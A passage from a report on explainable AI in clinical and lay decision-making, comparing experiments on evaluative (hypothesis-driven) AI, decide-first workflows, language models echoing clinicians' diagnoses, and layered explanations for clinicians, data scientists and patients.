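Here e is the finding, h the hypothesis and h̄ its negation. Suppose that 60% of breathless patients with heart failure have swollen legs, compared with 20% of those without it. The ratio is 3 and the weight is 1.10, so swollen legs triple the odds of heart failure. If 20% of all breathless patients have heart failure, the probability for a patient with swollen legs is 43%:

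$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.6}{0.2}=0.75,\qquad \frac{0.75}{1+0.75}\approx 0.43$$

A negative weight counts against the hypothesis. If 10% of patients with heart failure have a fever and 40% of patients without it do, a fever has a weight of −1.39. The two weights add up to −0.29, and the probability falls to 16%, slightly below its starting value.

Adding weights this way is valid only if the findings are independent, both among patients with heart failure and among those without it. Swollen legs and sudden weight gain can both come from retained fluid, so a tool that adds their full weights counts some of the evidence twice.

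A weight also compares the hypothesis with all its rivals at once. Suppose a quarter of the patients without heart failure have a clot and the rest have pneumonia. Swollen legs occur in 50% of the clot patients and 10% of the pneumonia patients, which is still 20% of the two groups combined, so the weight for heart failure is still 1.10. But swollen legs are almost as common with a clot as with heart failure, so they hardly help the clinician choose between those two. She needs a direct comparison of the two, which Miller's design also allows.

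### The house-price experiment

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 302 lay people from the US, the UK and Australia. Each person judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six of its features, such as age and location, and gave a probability for each price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

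One group saw the AI's answer and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the answer. The hypothesis-driven group saw the weights for all three prices, also without the answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
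| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability that an answer is right and the actual result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score improves when people are less confident in wrong answers, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean more right answers.

Compared with the recommendation, the hypothesis-driven design improved the Brier score a little, with an effect size r of 0.20. By the usual convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The design reduced over-reliance (agreeing with the AI when it is wrong) much more (r = 0.45), but it increased under-reliance (disagreeing with the AI when it is right) (r = 0.25). All three groups took about 18 minutes.

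An AI that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people agree with it less. Here the hypothesis-driven design reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and agreement with right answers by 6.6. If these rates held for an AI that was right in a share q of cases, the gain and the loss would cancel out when

$$6.6\,q=20.6\,(1-q),\qquad q\approx 0.76$$

With an AI that is right more than about 76% of the time, the recommendation would lead to more right answers, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then chose the right one. The result therefore depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, though the rates would probably change as people got used to a better AI.

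Le and colleagues then asked 95 new participants to explain their choices in writing. For most of the houses, the hypothesis-driven group mentioned the evidence more than the other groups did. But for one house with a high price, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price, and everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium. Hiding the AI's answer does little to prevent mistakes when the evidence points to the same wrong answer.

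Participants in both experiments already had the evidence for all three prices on the screen, so they didn't have to name a hypothesis. The results therefore support showing evidence about every option more than they support forming a hypothesis first. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that asks users to pick one of seven skin diagnoses before it shows the evidence, but the paper tests only how accurately the tool's models classify images.

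### An experiment that found no improvement

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, came closer to Miller's design by letting people decide when to see the evidence. In the experiment, 375 lay people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some had no help, while others saw the AI's estimate, the evidence from SHAP, or both. The evaluative group had one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against.

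The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.173 with the estimate alone, 0.185 with the evidence alone, 0.200 with no help, 0.201 with both, and 0.230 in the evaluative group. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences weren't statistically significant overall (p = 0.154), but a large benefit from the evaluative approach is unlikely for this task, because the 95% confidence interval for the evaluative group against the group with both runs from about 0.01 better to 0.07 worse.

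Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group also opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals. When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of three characteristics, such as age or a university degree, while the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI help may have left some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

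The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Information about each case | 6 features | 20 characteristics |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| How often the AI was right | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence | Already on the screen | Behind two buttons |
| Largest bonus | £2 | £6 |

The participants were lay people recruited through the same website, so expertise is unlikely to explain the difference. The bonus probably doesn't explain it either, since more money should have encouraged people to look at the evidence. Kornowicz added written descriptions after people struggled with bar charts in a pretest, so his evidence should have been easier to understand.

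The AI's accuracy and the number of possible answers are more likely explanations. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, which is very close to the accuracy at which the gain and loss in the house-price experiment would cancel out. His participants also had only two possible answers, so there was no third hypothesis to explore. The evaluative design took two extra clicks to give them roughly what an ordinary SHAP chart would have.

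The buttons may also have done some harm. People who saw the same evidence without having to click scored 0.185, compared with 0.230 for those who had to click. But this is one of ten possible comparisons between the five groups, and it was chosen after the overall test found no significant difference, so another experiment would need to test it.

### How much evidence people require

Two designs can lead to equally accurate decisions but different kinds of mistake. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 lay people in the UK whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some people had no AI, some saw a recommendation with or without further material, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

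Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller also estimated each person's criterion, a measure of how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$c=-\tfrac12\,\bigl[Z(H)+Z(F)\bigr]$$

A plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. In the hypothesis-driven group, the criterion fell by only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance. People in that group were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation.

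The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't necessarily for the worse. People without AI were cautious about saying yes, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point. Whether that is good depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A detective should worry about accusing the wrong person, while a doctor screening for sepsis may worry more about missing a case. The gap between the hypothesis-driven design and the plain recommendation is only 0.10, with a standard error of probably about 0.06, so the experiment doesn't clearly show a difference between them.

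People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion for calling a theme real was no more stable than other people's. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but that is too strong a conclusion from a study of lay people solving word puzzles.

### People who look for support

The main objection to evaluative AI is that people who start with a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that supports it. In the example, a clinician who considers the swollen legs but overlooks the fever will put the chance of heart failure at 43% instead of 16%. If the AI had recommended pneumonia, she would at least have seen a competing diagnosis.

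Miller replies that the tool also shows the evidence against her hypothesis. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that starting from a hypothesis isn't the problem. But the trainees who did best may have been more skilled, in which case giving the others a list of counter-evidence wouldn't make them decide as well.

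People also have to read the list. In Kornowicz's click data, people who opened one side usually opened the other within seconds, which is mildly reassuring. The main problem seems to have been that they weren't interested, rather than that they preferred one side. However, nobody had asked them to commit to an answer first, and they had no professional pride at stake. The clicks also don't measure how much weight people gave to what they read.

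Even when the tool shows evidence for and against a diagnosis, the clinician can count the same evidence twice. She probably suspected heart failure because she had seen the swollen legs. If the tool then lists swollen legs as evidence for heart failure and she treats this as new support, she triples the odds a second time and reaches 69%. Evaluative AI helps her weigh what is already in the record, but a confirmatory test needs evidence other than the findings that gave her the idea. The tool could reduce the risk by asking which findings made her suspect heart failure and marking them in the list.

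The reply also doesn't help with hypotheses she never names. If she doesn't think of a clot, she won't ask about one. Highlighting the likely options, as in Miller's sketch, would solve this but bring back a mild form of recommendation. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that several models built from different sources could debate the hypotheses and the evidence. The debate might then include the clot, but this is a research agenda and not yet a tested system.

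### Doctors who decide first

Evaluative AI never gives an answer. Another way to protect a clinician's judgement is to show her the AI's answer only after she has written down her own. This is easier to build, and researchers have tested it on doctors, but Miller regards it as Bluster, his example of an AI that recommends answers, with a delay added.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an early experiment with radiologists, those who saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray agreed with the AI more than those who decided first. The AI was better than the radiologists, but those who saw its findings with the X-ray gained little because they over-relied on it and followed its mistakes. Those who decided first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, so they probably relied on it too little.

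Later trials with language models suggest that doctors who decide first can still make good use of advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own assessment of difficult cases. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI second and 85% when they used it first. The difference between using the AI first and second was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

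Unlike the radiologists, the doctors who decided first often revised their answers. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, kidney specialists also rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without. The AI alone reached 77.1%, so the specialists still didn't use all of its help.

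The best order probably depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so following it closely did them little harm. If the hospital's tool were often wrong about breathless patients, a clinician who had diagnosed heart failure before seeing its answer could more easily notice the errors.

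### Recommendations that doctors improve

If recommendations mainly cause over-reliance, giving doctors less prescriptive advice should help when the AI performs poorly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians, using difficult cases in which always following the AI's recommendations would have led to the best treatment only 31.8% of the time, according to a panel of experts.

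| What physicians saw | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |
| No AI | 47.1% |

The single recommendation did significantly better than the options to avoid, though none of the three types of advice differed significantly from having no AI. Physicians chose the recommended treatment more often than without AI, even when it was poor. But when the advice was poor, they tended to move to a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly more fluid, which was often better. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. When given options to consider, which resemble Miller's highlighted diagnoses, physicians leaned towards the listed treatments whether the list was good or poor. Some found conflicting options frustrating.

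This counts against the idea that experts reason better simply because they don't see a single answer. It doesn't refute evaluative AI, since no group could propose a treatment and get evidence for and against it. Bad advice is also unusually easy to improve on in sepsis treatment, because a doctor can adjust a dose, whereas the clinician with the breathless patient can't get from "pneumonia" to "heart failure" by a small adjustment.

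### Language models that repeat the doctor's hypothesis

When the AI is a language model, having the doctor answer first can create a new problem, because the doctor's answers can influence the model's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Even so, the model's "independent" list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the model had not seen the doctor's diagnoses.

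In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing a clinician's reasoning first affects AI models' accuracy, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while some newer ones barely changed. When the clinician's reasoning was good, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, but they may partly have copied it from the clinician's list.

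A clinician who names heart failure could therefore get her own guess back as a second opinion. This is worse than ordinary confirmation bias because she may look for an independent view and believe she has found one. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, and this recovered the lost accuracy in all three. Weights of evidence from a fixed statistical model avoid the problem because they don't depend on which hypothesis the user favours.

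The model can also answer without seeing the clinician's hypothesis, even if she gives it before seeing the model's answer. The hospital could run the language model on the patient's record before she types anything and store the result. She would then enter heart failure as her hypothesis, read the evidence for and against it, and see the stored answer last.

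## Choosing an explanation when user and purpose vary together

The doctors who tried out AI advice and the lay people who judged house prices differed in both knowledge and purpose. When the results of two such studies conflict, either difference could be the reason. Ziadeh and Knoche looked for such reasons in their 2025 survey by sorting studies by who is analysing, what they are analysing, and why.

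"Who" covers the three kinds of expertise. "Why" covers the choice between exploratory and confirmatory analysis, as well as three types of task. Diagnostic tasks, such as checking whether a patient received the treatment in the guidelines, concern the present and have nearly complete data. Prognostic tasks, such as estimating readmission, use incomplete data to predict the future. Ziadeh and Knoche add inferential tasks, in which people explain a past event with incomplete data. The data scientist's problem with the high scores from one ward is inferential. "What" covers the data and the case, including the number of variables and how clear-cut the decision is.

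### Three disagreements

Studies disagree about over-reliance, or automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine that found it and four that did not. They think the difference depends largely on whether participants had a stake in the task. For example, crowd workers who predict whether a criminal will reoffend have little reason to check the AI's answer and good reason to finish quickly. The table sorts the studies Ziadeh and Knoche cite.

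| Participants and task | Found over-reliance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with no stake in the task | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts on a task outside their work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts on a realistic task | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

Studies also disagree about global explanations. Two found that these explanations helped people understand a model, and two found that they only added work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that global explanations help when people make predictions from tables of data, because the link between the data and the prediction is hard to see. People looking at a text or a scan can check for themselves whatever the model has highlighted.

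In four studies of conversational systems, which let people analyse data by typing requests, users with expertise in the domain or in analysis wanted the system to state its methods, such as which statistical test it had run. In two other studies, lay users were content with the results alone. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that experts ask about methods because they know that the method can change the result, or that their decisions affect other people.

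### How far to trust the pattern

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey contains some counting mistakes. They list one study twice among the nine that found over-reliance, which leaves eight, but they cite ten when they describe the participants. Three of the studies in this comparison are missing from their main table. They give the survey's size as both 37 studies and 41 papers, and the table has 40 entries from 37 papers. They also report that only twelve of the 41 papers tested the domain experts the systems were meant for, but one of the twelve appears twice. This mistake hardly matters, because eleven of 37 is almost the same proportion.

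A bigger problem is that Ziadeh and Knoche found their explanations by looking through the studies, which makes them leads, like the data scientist's flagged groups. Take the 14 studies in the table above. If the four that found no over-reliance were scattered at random, the chance that all four would be among the seven with realistic tasks is

$$\binom{7}{4}\bigg/\binom{14}{4}=\frac{35}{1001}\approx 0.035$$

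or 7% if we also count the opposite pattern. But the survey has about ten characteristics that could have explained the split. If each divided the studies into two equal groups independently of the others, the chance that at least one would show a split this clean is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

The groups also differ in several ways at once. Crowd workers had less knowledge, less at stake and a different kind of pay, and Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge that most studies that found over-reliance used prognostic tasks, which are harder. Sample size could also matter, because hundreds of crowd workers are much easier to recruit than hundreds of doctors, and a small study can easily miss a real bias.

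The survey's account of global explanations doesn't match its own table. Ziadeh and Knoche describe the two unfavourable studies as prognostic tasks with material such as text, but the table lists one as prognostic with tabular data and the other as diagnostic. They also cite a study by Wang and Yin on both sides of the dispute. Its results may have differed between its two tasks, but Ziadeh and Knoche don't say so. They add that people using conversational systems wanted explanations in prognostic tasks and control in diagnostic ones, but they cite the same two studies for both parts of the claim.

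The table is more useful as an overview of what researchers have studied. Sorting its 40 entries by both user and purpose shows how closely the two are correlated.

| | Exploratory only | Confirmatory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 26 | 2 | 0 |

Eight of the ten entries with a confirmatory task involved domain experts, while nearly all the entries without domain experts were purely exploratory. If domain experts in this research want different explanations than other people do, their purpose may be the reason.

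Ziadeh and Knoche also use "exploratory" and "confirmatory" more loosely than this report does. They tend to count a task as exploratory if people see the AI's recommendation before they can form their own opinion, but a crowd worker who accepts or rejects a prediction isn't really searching for hypotheses. Their confirmatory tasks require a hypothesis but not new evidence, so they are closer to the example of the clinician who suspects heart failure than to her check on Friday discharges.

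### Four cases at the hospital

The hospital still has to decide which explanations to show the clinician and the data scientist. Each of them does both exploratory and confirmatory analysis, which gives four cases. The clinician is an expert in medicine but a novice in analysis and AI, while the data scientist is an expert in analysis and AI.

| Case | Explanation that fits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
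| Clinician exploring | Ranked reasons for many patients, side by side | All the main factors, with order and direction |
| Data scientist exploring | Subgroup search and a curve for each patient, with a record of what the search covered | As many inputs as possible, in rough numbers |
| Clinician testing | One result, compared with the rule she wrote down | Only the input in question, in a rounded number |
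| Data scientist testing | The same result, with each patient's outputs, the control and the method | Only the inputs that the hypothesis and its rival mention, in exact numbers |

When the clinician is looking for ideas, ranked lists for forty patients will probably help her more than an exact chart for one. The lists should include factors that lower the score as well as those that raise it, because either could surprise her. She doesn't need decimals because she is looking for recurring patterns. Ziadeh and Knoche cite a study by Warren and colleagues in which people made better decisions, and caught more wrong recommendations, when the data came in categories instead of ordered values. That study supports low resolution for decisions, though not specifically for exploration.

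The best evidence that AI novices can find leads with simple materials comes from *Better Together?* by Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024). They asked 43 people without AI expertise whether an Austrian employment agency should use an algorithm that scores jobseekers' chances of finding work. Twelve worked alone and 31 in eight groups. Participants could consult 36 printed sheets, each answering a question about the system.

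One group compared two example jobseekers. The algorithm gave a woman with a degree, who would work in IT, a 30% chance of finding a job, and gave a cleaner who had only finished compulsory schooling, a man, 52%. In another group, a social counsellor read the list of weights and objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. The counsellor and two others in the group switched from supporting the algorithm to opposing it. The counsellor's point about the weights is a fact about the model, but the comparison of the two jobseekers is only a lead, because other differences between them might explain the gap. Schmude and colleagues didn't count how many of the participants' leads proved correct, or test whether more exact sheets would have produced better ones.

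In every session, their participants also asked about the system's context, including why the agency wanted it and whether jobseekers could appeal. A list of inputs would not answer these questions, so people new to the hospital's model may need a short account of what it is for before they look at any scores.

Ziadeh and Knoche would probably recommend global explanations for the clinician, since they report that domain experts rely on these more than on local ones. But they cite only Wang and Yin's study for this, and elsewhere they describe its participants as crowd workers with no knowledge of the task. The hospital shouldn't take the clinician's charts away on this evidence.

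The data scientist also needs breadth, but she can steer a search herself. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people with analysis expertise usually have their own ways of working and want AI to carry out the steps they choose, though suggestions of other methods can help them. This favours a subgroup search that she can adjust and rerun. The evidence on precision is weaker. Expert data scientists in the Titanic study preferred dense plots, but nobody has measured whether such plots lead to more true discoveries.

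Now take the clinician's hypothesis that a Friday discharge raises the model's score by at least 2 points. Suppose that changing the day raises the scores of 200 new patients by 3.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between patients. The lower limit for the true average, with a 5% error rate, is

$$3.0-1.645\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 2.4$$

The clinician could read, "Changing the day to Friday raised the score by about 3 points on average, which meets your 2-point threshold. Changing it to Wednesday made almost no difference." This explanation leaves out almost every input but is exact about the one she asked about. It also applies her rule, so she doesn't have to interpret a margin of error. The same approach works for a patient who wants to know whether another man's admissions raised his own score. He needs one accurate counterfactual, in words that don't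 assume medical knowledge.

Little direct evidence supports this design. In the evaluative AI experiments, lay people benefited slightly or not at all from seeing evidence without a recommendation, and none wrote down a rule in advance. The philosophy students who explored a language model struggled to design general tests, which is a reason to let a colleague or a tool design the clinician's check.

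The data scientist needs enough detail to check the result herself, including how the 200 patients were selected and how much each one's score changed. An average of 3 points could mean that almost everyone's score rose a little or that a few people's scores rose a lot. She may want scores for forty other inputs, but she doesn't need them, and seeing them before she has recorded the result may tempt her to change the hypothesis. The case for this explanation comes mostly from statistics and from how SHAP works. Only one entry in Ziadeh and Knoche's table involves people with analysis expertise in a confirmatory task, and it is about evaluating user experience.

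All four explanations have to be sound. Purpose mainly determines how many inputs they cover, and expertise how much of the working they include. This division is a hypothesis too, because none of these studies varied expertise, purpose and precision together. The trial of experts and novices described earlier would need about 360 people, so running it once for each purpose would take about 720.

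### Defaults and layers

The hospital can't write a new explanation for every person and question. It could set a default for each job, so that clinicians see ranked reasons and data scientists see plots. This is easy to set up, but the hospital can't tell from a job title when a clinician stops exploring and starts testing. A default for each page would match her purpose more closely. She could see the ranked reasons when she opens a patient's record, and a form for her hypothesis when she opens a testing page.

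Another option is to let people choose how much detail they see. Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022), in *Is More Always Better?*, studied this with RIMA, a system that recommended Twitter posts to researchers based on the topics of their publications. It offered three levels of explanation:

| Level | What the user saw |
|---|---|
| Basic | The matching topic, highlighted in the post, and a similarity score |
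| Intermediate | A grid of how closely each of the user's topics matched each keyword in the post |
| Advanced | A worked example of how the algorithm turns topics and posts into numbers and compares them |

Of the 26 participants who commented on the levels, 23 found having a choice helpful. One expected to want more detail "when something goes wrong", which suggests that the right level depends on purpose as well as on the person. Five participants didn't want several levels, and one of them preferred to have the system select a single suitable explanation.

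However, the researchers asked all 31 participants to examine and rate every explanation. The study therefore shows that people like having a choice, but not which level they would open unprompted or whether it would improve their decisions.

The levels differed in more than precision. Chatti and colleagues describe the basic explanation as low in soundness, although nothing in it seems to be false. In this report's terms, it is incomplete and coarse. The advanced explanation replaced the user's own topics with example values, so it was closer to a global explanation than to a more detailed local one. Some people complained that it was the same for every post, and others couldn't read the small print, so their low ratings may have had little to do with the amount of detail.

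The results give little support for choosing a level of explanation by expertise. People who rated their knowledge of AI and recommender systems as low found the basic and intermediate explanations less efficient than other people did, so even the simplest level wasn't especially easy for novices. But efficiency was the only one of seven ratings for which the effect of the level depended significantly on technical expertise. *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022) found no such effect on any of the seven when RIMA explained how it had inferred people's interests. In 14 independent tests, chance would produce at least one significant result about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Domain knowledge made no significant difference in either paper, but the questionnaire asked about knowledge of Twitter, while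 the posts were about topics that the participants had published on.

People who enjoy demanding thinking were more satisfied with the advanced explanation of their interests than with the basic one, but they liked the advanced explanation of the recommendations least. So the hospital couldn't use a personality questionnaire to choose the level of explanation either.

One result does support putting a short explanation first. In *Input or Output*, by Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), people rated how much each explanation helped them judge recommendations faster. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 for the basic level and 3.1 for the advanced one, while satisfaction didn't differ significantly. All three papers apparently report on the same 31 people, so they don't confirm one another.

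### Words that people know

A short first layer doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what its inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to find out which inputs people think they understand. It has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, and people say how strongly they agree with each. Each of the 1,440 participants rated three of nine inputs from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol and credit score. The researchers used half of the participants for exploratory analysis, to select the statements, and the other half for confirmatory analysis, to check that the statements grouped together in the same way.

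The check supports the structure of the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that people with high scores understand the inputs. A patient might feel sure he understands "creatinine" because he has confused it with creatine, the gym supplement.

Rossberg and colleagues want designers to use the scores when they select a model's inputs. If the hospital dropped creatinine because of its score, the model might become less accurate. The hospital could instead keep creatinine and use the questionnaire to choose the plainest name for it. A question about what a high result means would then identify people who are confident but wrong.

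### Conversations with a language model

In a conversation, people can say what they already know and what they want to find out. Ziadeh and Knoche report that several studies found analysing data this way less mentally demanding than using traditional tools. Domain experts wanted brief answers that they could act on, while domain novices also wanted the system to explain the concepts. The clinician could therefore ask only what log-odds are, and the patient could ask only about kidneys. But very few studies compared different designs, and Ziadeh and Knoche found none on whether a system should explain why it recommends a particular analysis.

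One recommendation is to let domain experts who are novices in analysis state a hypothesis, so that the system can point them to relevant findings. A clinician would then not have to choose a chart, but her test could become a search for evidence that supports her hypothesis. If she asks whether Fridays matter, the system might try several analyses and report the one that found an effect. A language model may also be biased towards her hypothesis, as some models were towards doctors' diagnoses. It would be safer for the language model to pass her question to a fixed procedure that runs the check on new patients, and then put the result into words.

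A conversation also leaves a dated record. If the clinician asked about Mondays, weekends and two wards before she asked about Fridays, her colleagues can see that Friday was at least the fifth idea she tried.

### When people choose the wrong detail

Layered and conversational explanations both depend on people asking for what they need, which they may not know. The novices who judged unfamiliar numerals did better with one kind of example but didn't find it more helpful. People who wrongly believe that they understand also have no reason to open another layer. In the jobseeker study, Schmude and colleagues set four tasks about a fictional man, such as working out whether his chance of a job was high, medium or low. Of the 27 participants who rated their understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5 at the end, 14 got no more than two tasks right. Someone guessing would get 1.7 right on average.

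Splitting the information into layers caused some of the trouble. The first sheet on the system's details gave rough weights, and the exact weights were on a deeper level. Members of one group realised that they needed exact values, but none of the groups managed to calculate Harald's score, although people who worked alone often did.

People who worked alone got an average of 3.2 tasks right, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. They may have concentrated better, but they also had 20 minutes instead of 15, and 11 of the 12 had been to university, compared with about half of the people in groups. Several missed having someone to talk to. The hospital could let patients read an explanation in their own time and then discuss it with a nurse, who might notice any misunderstandings.

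Letting users choose an explanation can also lead to what Ziadeh and Knoche describe as customization bias, in which people trust a system too much because they think its output reflects their own input. A clinician who chose the level of detail herself might trust the 34% more, although her choice had no effect on it.

Despite these problems, the hospital may still do better by letting clinicians choose. Suppose a short explanation is best for 70 of every 100 clinicians and a full one for the other 30. If everyone sees only the short one, 70 get the version that suits them. If the hospital adds a button for the full version, and 12 of the 30 who need it switch along with 7 of the 70 who don't, the total rises to 75. With no default, clinicians would have to choose correctly more than 70% of the time to do better than the short version alone. The button helps as long as more people switch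 to the right version than away from it. The RIMA studies didn't measure whether they do.

The hospital can reduce the harm from bad choices by putting anything that could change the decision in the first layer. For the 81-year-old, that means the warning to ring him unless the earlier admissions are wrong. The hospital could also show the full numbers automatically when a patient's score is close to the threshold. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on explanations most in unclear cases like these, so the extra detail would appear when clinicians are most likely to read it. The hospital would have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the extra layer to find out whether it helps, because clicks would show only that they had opened it.
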